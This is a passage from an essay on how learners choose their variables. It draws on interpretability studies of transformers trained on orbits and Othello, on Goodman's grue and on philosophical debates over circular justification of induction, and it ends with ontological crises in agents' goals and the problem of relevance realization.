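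The probe's results for orbits also depend on the choice of coordinates. The answers in its datasets were linear functions of Newton's variables. A network could instead encode the ellipse and the planet's place on it, which give the same information as position and velocity if the star's mass is known. But a simple function of position and velocity can be a complicated function of these other variables, so such a network might do badly on the probe even though it kept all the information about the state.

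### Kepler's variables and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions caused part of the problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so neighbouring positions began with unrelated codes. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the trained network's codes, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

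They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using the coordinates themselves and adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use, and looked for Newton's and Kepler's variables in its internal values with linear probes. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of those values, and an R² of 1 means that the estimates match the true quantity exactly.

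| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With only two positions, a network can't fit an ellipse directly. It can, however, use the approximation

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

where Δt is the time between positions, and the acceleration comes from the force. Two positions were enough because every star in these data had the same gravitational strength, which a network could learn as a constant. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten, and two positions of a planet wouldn't reveal it.

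This is good evidence that a design choice can determine which physical variables a network encodes. But both kinds of network did the same task, and the kind with Kepler's variables made more accurate long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues suspect that Newton's variables would do better in situations unlike the training data. The linear probes they used show that a network encodes force, but not that it would use force to learn something new. They acknowledge that a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for.

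### From the Earth to the Sun

An earlier network, SciNet, seemed to repeat Copernicus's discovery. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues trained it to predict the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, given earlier directions. The data were simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. SciNet stored two numbers, each a linear combination of φ_E and φ_M, the directions of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Its error was below 0.4%, according to *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019).

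SciNet's choice of variables depended largely on its architecture, which required the stored numbers to change in the same very simple way at every step. Seen from the Sun, the Earth moves by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°, so on circular orbits their angles, φ_E and φ_M, grow steadily. Seen from the Earth, Mars speeds up, slows down and sometimes appears to go backwards, so its direction doesn't meet the requirement. Combinations such as φ_E + φ_M and φ_E − φ_M also grow steadily, so SciNet could store such mixtures instead of the angles themselves.

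*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the experiment with a network that could learn how its stored numbers change. The network again found combinations of the two angles, and learned that they change at constant speeds, so the result doesn't depend on building in constant speeds. But the choice of variables probably still depended on a preference for simple equations. The Earth's orbit lies inside Mars's, so the directions of the Sun and Mars from the Earth are enough to work out both φ_E and φ_M. Equations of motion therefore exist in the original variables too, but they are more complicated.

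These angles also do not determine which body is at rest. In Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century system, the Sun circles a stationary Earth and Mars circles the Sun. The Sun's direction from the Earth is φ_E + 180°, and the direction of Mars from the Sun is φ_M, so SciNet's two numbers work equally well in Brahe's system and in Copernicus's.

### Whose piece is it?

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white pieces. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without showing it a board. They found a representation of the board in its activity and linked it causally to the predicted moves, using the same kind of test as causal abstraction. But only nonlinear probes seemed to distinguish black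 pieces from white ones reliably.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code by changing the question. Othello-GPT encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means that the piece belongs to the player about to move. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

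colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it misses the colour even when the activity contains both. Black is to "mine" as grue is to green, with the turn in place of the date.

The less familiar variable, "mine" and "yours", has an obvious advantage here because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. A network that used black and white would need to apply the rule differently on alternate turns. The researchers had looked for an encoding of the board by colour, but the network had encoded it relative to the player.

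Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller Othello networks and tested whether they used their internal code for the board to choose moves. A one-layer network made legal moves about 95% of the time and had a linear code for the board, but changing that code didn't change its moves accordingly. In a four-layer network, changing the code did change the moves accordingly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that they learned similar board features.

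Vafa and colleagues' probe gives a less favorable result. It tests only whether a network can tell if two lists of moves lead to the same board, so it doesn't matter whether the network uses "mine" or "black". Their transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but after fine-tuning it tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. Its score for telling boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned another network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

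The transformer had still learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict which colour had more pieces, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same architecture without the earlier training. It seems to have learned the distinctions that mattered for the next move better than the others, as we would expect on the goal-based view.

### How far success narrows the choice

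An agent may have to make more distinctions to succeed at a wider range of tasks, much as value equivalence rules out more models when it has to hold for more policies. Posts in enough different places can force a robot arm to keep track of where its elbow is, but they can't force it to use one pair of angles rather than the other.

Limits on the learner can narrow the choice further. Calculating force helps a network given only two positions, and using one rule for both Othello players helps a network with few layers. When such a learner succeeds, its variables are probably well suited to its task and resources. They aren't necessarily right for every learner, since Kepler's variables became the better choice for predicting orbits when the network was given more past positions.

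The theorems also assume that an agent succeeds after every change on a list, or at every goal up to a certain depth, and show what it would then have to know. Nobody can fully observe such success. A real agent has only a finite record, which can't rule out variables like grue that would fail only later.

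## Does circularity defeat the justification?

An agent whose variables have worked so far will naturally expect them to keep working. It records its successes in those same variables and assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume's argument concerns that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he held that a strict proof would give the wrong kind of conclusion and that an argument from experience would be circular. Philosophers have since asked whether every circular argument of this kind is bad.

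### Rules that support themselves

In 1953, Richard Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of circular argument. A premise-circular argument has its conclusion among its premises, as in "the camera is reliable, so the camera is reliable". A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. "Induction has mostly worked, so it will work next time" is rule-circular. The premise covers only past cases, so it doesn't include the conclusion, but the step from those cases to the next one uses induction.

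The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* rejects premise-circular arguments but defends rule-circular ones, partly because nobody has another way to support a basic method. For example, an argument for a basic rule of logic has to use that rule, and anyone who tests their memory has to remember the results.

William Alston found a similar circle in arguments for the reliability of the senses. One could list many beliefs based on perception, note that each is true, and conclude that perception is reliable, but checking those beliefs requires using perception again. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, Alston did not think that this ruled the argument out. If beliefs are justified whenever they come from a reliable source, and perception is in fact reliable, then the premises are justified and can justify the conclusion.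 He objected that the same can be said of gazing into a crystal ball, so the argument doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

James Van Cleve accepts such circles because he thinks the alternative is scepticism. If people had to know that a source was reliable before they could learn anything from it, they could never begin to learn. He also points out that coherentists, who rely on mutual support among beliefs, reach the same conclusion by the same steps.

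An example from Jonathan Vogel shows why this is uncomfortable. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is accurate. Each time she looks at it, she notes what it shows and then uses that reading to judge how much fuel is in the tank. The two always match, so she concludes that the gauge is accurate. But they would also match if the gauge were stuck at "full", so the matches are no evidence of its accuracy. Measuring the fuel with a dipstick would provide evidence, because the two readings would eventually differ if the gauge were stuck.

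It therefore helps to ask whether a circular test could have gone badly. Induction's record could have been bad, because people make predictions before the events and some of them fail. Vision is a harder case. Alvin Goldman suggested that if vision went wrong at random, people would notice the many inconsistent beliefs it produced. They might not notice if it went wrong systematically. A learner with a grue-like variable would have the problem of systematic error, because its mistakes would all come after a certain date.

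### Counter-induction

The standard objection to rule-circular arguments is that bad rules can support themselves too. Counter-induction is the rule that if most As so far have been B, the next A will not be B. Most counter-inductions have failed, so by counter-induction the next one will succeed.

| Record of the rule so far | What induction predicts about its own next use | What counter-induction predicts about its own next use |
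|---|---|---|
| Mostly successes | Success | Failure |
| Mostly failures | Failure | Success |

Counter-induction supports itself only while it is failing, because if it began to succeed, its users would have to expect it to fail. People who use induction can at least discover by their own method that it is doing badly. But this difference won't persuade committed counter-inductivists, who agree that their method has failed and take that as evidence that it will succeed.

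The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a method is acceptable until shown to be unreliable, because justification has to start from the beliefs and methods people already have. Counter-induction has a bad record, so it counts as unreliable. This argument itself uses induction, so it won't persuade a determined opponent, but it seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to change methods. It helps less with grue, which has no bad record yet.

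### Two learners and one emerald

Suppose two learners both use induction, but one records emeralds as green or blue and the other as grue or bleen. Until 2030, the argument "my variable has worked, so it will keep working" supports both equally well. In 2031, they see a new green emerald.

| | Green learner | Grue learner |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds recorded before 2030 | All green | All grue |
| Prediction for 2031 | Green | Grue |
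| Observation in 2031 | Green | Bleen |
| Result | Success | Failure |

The grue learner can record its failure without using the word "green", but it needs a camera and a clock to recognise a bleen emerald. Without a clock, it might apply "grue" to anything that gave the same camera reading as the earlier emeralds. It would then count the new emerald as a success, but its word "grue" would mean "green", and the two learners would never have disagreed. Even with a clock, it could insist that it had misread the date, as Sofia insisted that Omar had botched his intervention. To prevent this, it would have to decide before 2030 which readings would count as bleen.

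A circular method can therefore fail a test if its rivals predict different observations. No emerald examined before 2030 provides such a test, and no emerald ever could if the rivals were only redescriptions of each other. The failed test refuted the grue learner's claim that all emeralds are grue, but the learner could keep its vocabulary and say that emeralds are grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. It would then agree with the green learner about every emerald.

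The failure of the 2030 version of grue also does not rule out other versions. One that switches in 2040 will have as good a record as green until then.

Probability offers some help. Suppose a learner gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of one in a million and divides the rest among hypotheses on which new emeralds are blue from 2030, from 2031, and so on, each half as probable as the one before. Every year from 2030, someone examines a new emerald, and it is green. After 20 emeralds, the probability that all emeralds are green is just over 50%, and after 30 it is 99.9%.

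A learner that started with "grue" would also reach the right answer, provided it gave "all emeralds are green" some probability at the start. As with the choice of a universal computer, a bad start only delays this, but the delay can be arbitrarily long.

### When a circle selects something

Some circles lead to one answer, while others accept whatever one starts with. Suppose an engineer adjusts the arm's camera until its reading for the elbow, c, matches the joint encoder's reading, e, and adjusts the encoder to match the camera. The only requirement is that c = e, which 20° and 20° satisfy as well as 50° and 50°. Now suppose the engineer sets each reading halfway between the other one and an outside measurement of 20°:

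c = ½e + 10

e = ½c + 10

The readings still depend on each other, but the only solution is c = e = 20. Repeated adjustment leads there from any starting point. The general pattern is visible in the equation x = ax + b, which defines x partly in terms of itself:

| Values of a and b | Solutions |
|---|---|
| a is not 1 | Exactly one, b/(1 − a) |
| a is 1 and b is 0 | Every number |
| a is 1 and b is not 0 | None |

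The bisimulation distance has a unique solution for a similar reason, but a network that only has to predict its own representation can do so in many ways, including by giving every input the same representation.

We can therefore test a circular justification formally by counting the answers that would pass it. Roxanne's procedure would pass any gauge. The rule "keep a variable if its predictions have come true" passes both green and grue until 2030, and only green once the new emerald arrives. Goodman's mutual adjustment of rules and inferences, a circle he called virtuous, excludes some combinations because certain rules conflict with inferences that nobody will give up. But it would also pass the rules of a community that had always said "grue".

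A circular procedure can have only one solution, and that solution can still be wrong, because its accuracy depends on information from outside the circle. If the outside measurement were 25° when the true angle was 20°, the engineer's readings would settle on 25° just as firmly.

### Starting without evidence

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared the propositions that people hold fixed during an inquiry to the hinges of a door, which must stay put if the door is to turn. He thought that people can neither justify nor know these hinge propositions, but need them in order to inquire at all. Crispin Wright (2004) held that people have an entitlement to such propositions, a kind of justification that requires no evidence. He argued that refusing to take anything for granted would only lead to cognitive paralysis.

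Duncan Pritchard objected that this makes it practical to assume one's sources are reliable, but gives no reason to think they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nothing in Wright's account stops people who have the entitlement from also using Alston's circular argument. Wright's argument has a further problem when applied to choosing variables, because it seems to entitle the grue learner to grue. Only a learner with no hinges would be paralysed, and the grue learner has hinges and can inquire perfectly well.

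In a 1950 essay, Rudolf Carnap distinguished questions asked within a linguistic framework from the question of whether to adopt the framework. He treated adoption as a practical decision that depends on how simple, efficient and fruitful the framework is. This seems right for choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is less satisfying when frameworks come with different expectations, because a claim that "green" will be more fruitful than "grue" after 2030 is itself a prediction.

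Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never put it into dry dock, and W. V. Quine adopted the image. The sailors can replace any plank while they stand on the others, much as an engineer can test the camera and the joint encoders in turn. On this view, circularity is a normal feature of revising beliefs, and it is no more of a problem for the choice of variables than for anything else we revise.

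Quine suggested that natural selection had favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led to good predictions, so the human preference for "green" over "grue" was probably no accident. He knew that this argument relied on induction and didn't think that was a fault. A bigger difficulty is that creatures who sorted things by "grue" would have predicted just as well until now.

Hans Reichenbach tried to show that people have nothing to lose by using induction, even though it may fail. Suppose someone wants to know what share of a coin's tosses will be heads in the long run. Reichenbach's rule is to assume that the share observed so far will continue, and to correct the estimate as more results arrive. If the share approaches a limit, the estimates will eventually come as close to that limit as one likes and stay that close. If there is no limit, no method can find one.

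But infinitely many rules pass this test, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One of them takes the observed frequency f of heads after n tosses and adds (1 − 2f)/n. After a single head, Reichenbach's rule gives 1 and the other rule gives 0. After two heads and a tail, they give 2/3 and 5/9. The correction shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue, so both rules approach the same limit. Reichenbach preferred his own because it was simpler to use, but he didn't think this made it more likely to be true.

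The same freedom extends to variables. Suppose people examine 1,000 emeralds before 2030 and many more afterwards, and all of them are green. A learner that applies Reichenbach's rule to green estimates a frequency of 1 throughout. A learner that applies it to grue also starts at 1, but its estimate falls to ½ after 1,000 new emeralds and to 1/10 after 9,000. The true limit for grue is 0, so the rule approaches the correct value in both vocabularies. But in the meantime, the grue learner expects many blue emeralds that never appear.

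### Acquiring new variables

A learner that revises its description from within may need variables it did not start with. If its goals refer to the old variables, replacing them can leave it without usable goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

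His solution is to map each state of the new model onto states of the old one and give it the value those old states had. The map can be probabilistic. To find it, a program also builds a map in the other direction and adjusts both until each model can simulate the other as well as possible. If the program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as it would from the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

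De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs was:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each |
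| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

So the agent still wants to stand at the right end. If it had wanted to stand at the old place 3, the new place 4 would have the full value and the middle place would have about half.

The program also found several other maps that no small adjustment could improve, so the agent's goals could depend on where the search started. The method assumes that each sensor and motor signal in the old model corresponds to the same signal in the new one. Without that assumption, a mirror image of the map, with left and right swapped throughout, would fit just as well, and an agent that used it would walk to the wrong end. The method takes the new model as given, so it doesn't explain how a learner could come up with one.

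The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø studied how probabilities should change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. Under their rule, "reverse Bayesianism", the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the next emerald has a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being blue, and then learns that emeralds might also be red. If they give red 20%, green falls to 72% and blue to 8%, which keeps the ratio at nine to one. The rule does not determine how much probability red should get.

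### Whether algorithms can tell what is relevant

Where could a new variable come from? Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, ask how a mind that can't know in advance what will be relevant can have expectations about relevance that aren't arbitrary. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that algorithms cannot fully solve this problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

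1. An algorithm can solve a problem only within a well-defined set of possibilities.
2. The features of the world that might matter to an agent form no such set, and relevant features have no common property by which to recognise them.
3. Something must therefore narrow down the possibilities first. If another algorithm does this, it needs a well-defined set of its own, and so on without end.
4. Rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because an agent has to know which features are relevant before it can tell which rule applies.
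5. Organisms do find out what is relevant, so they must do it in a way that is not wholly algorithmic.

Jaeger and colleagues trace this ability to the way organisms build and maintain themselves. An organism has to keep itself alive, which gives it goals of its own. Its goals, its possible actions and the opportunities it perceives continually change one another. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can mimic this process, but deny that any algorithm can capture it fully.

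Steps 1 to 4 are a version of the circularity argument, and they give good reason to think that no algorithm can choose its variables from nothing. Step 5 is less convincing, because organisms don't start from nothing either. Jaeger and colleagues say that a bacterium's responses to nutrients and toxins may come from the successes and failures of earlier generations. If inheritance can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is unclear why design and training can't stop it for a neural network. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that a network's purposes come from outside. That may be a reason to deny that the network is a true agent, but it doesn't prevent the network from forming new variables, as Othello-GPT did when it learned to distinguish "mine" from "yours" without being given that distinction.

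They also argue that even a network that learns without labels works within a format that somebody else supplied. This does limit the network, since a camera without a clock can't distinguish grue from bleen. People also have fixed senses, but they get around the limit by building instruments, such as a receiver that turns radio waves into sound. A robot could similarly put a thermometer in front of its camera and read the temperature from the same pixels.

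A blog review of the paper, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that the paper's idea of computation is too narrow. It suggests that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that life goes beyond what Turing machines can compute. This reply keeps the word "computation" but concedes most of the paper's point about ordinary computers.

In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) argue that being able to model a process computationally doesn't make the process a computation, which fits the distinction between capturing and mimicking. But they also point out that researchers have proved undecidability only in mathematical models of physics, not in nature itself. This weakens the comparison that Jaeger and colleagues draw with Gödel's theorems, which show that sufficiently rich formal systems of mathematics are incomplete.

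*Realize What Matters* (2026), by other researchers, turns the same theory of relevance into computational principles for organising large amounts of information around a task. A system built this way may only mimic what organisms do. But *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that no framework in cognitive science has yet solved the problem of relevance, so there is no complete account of what organisms do to compare the system with. A learner can still use a variable that came from mimicry to make predictions, and if they fail, it can find that out as the grue learner did in 2031.
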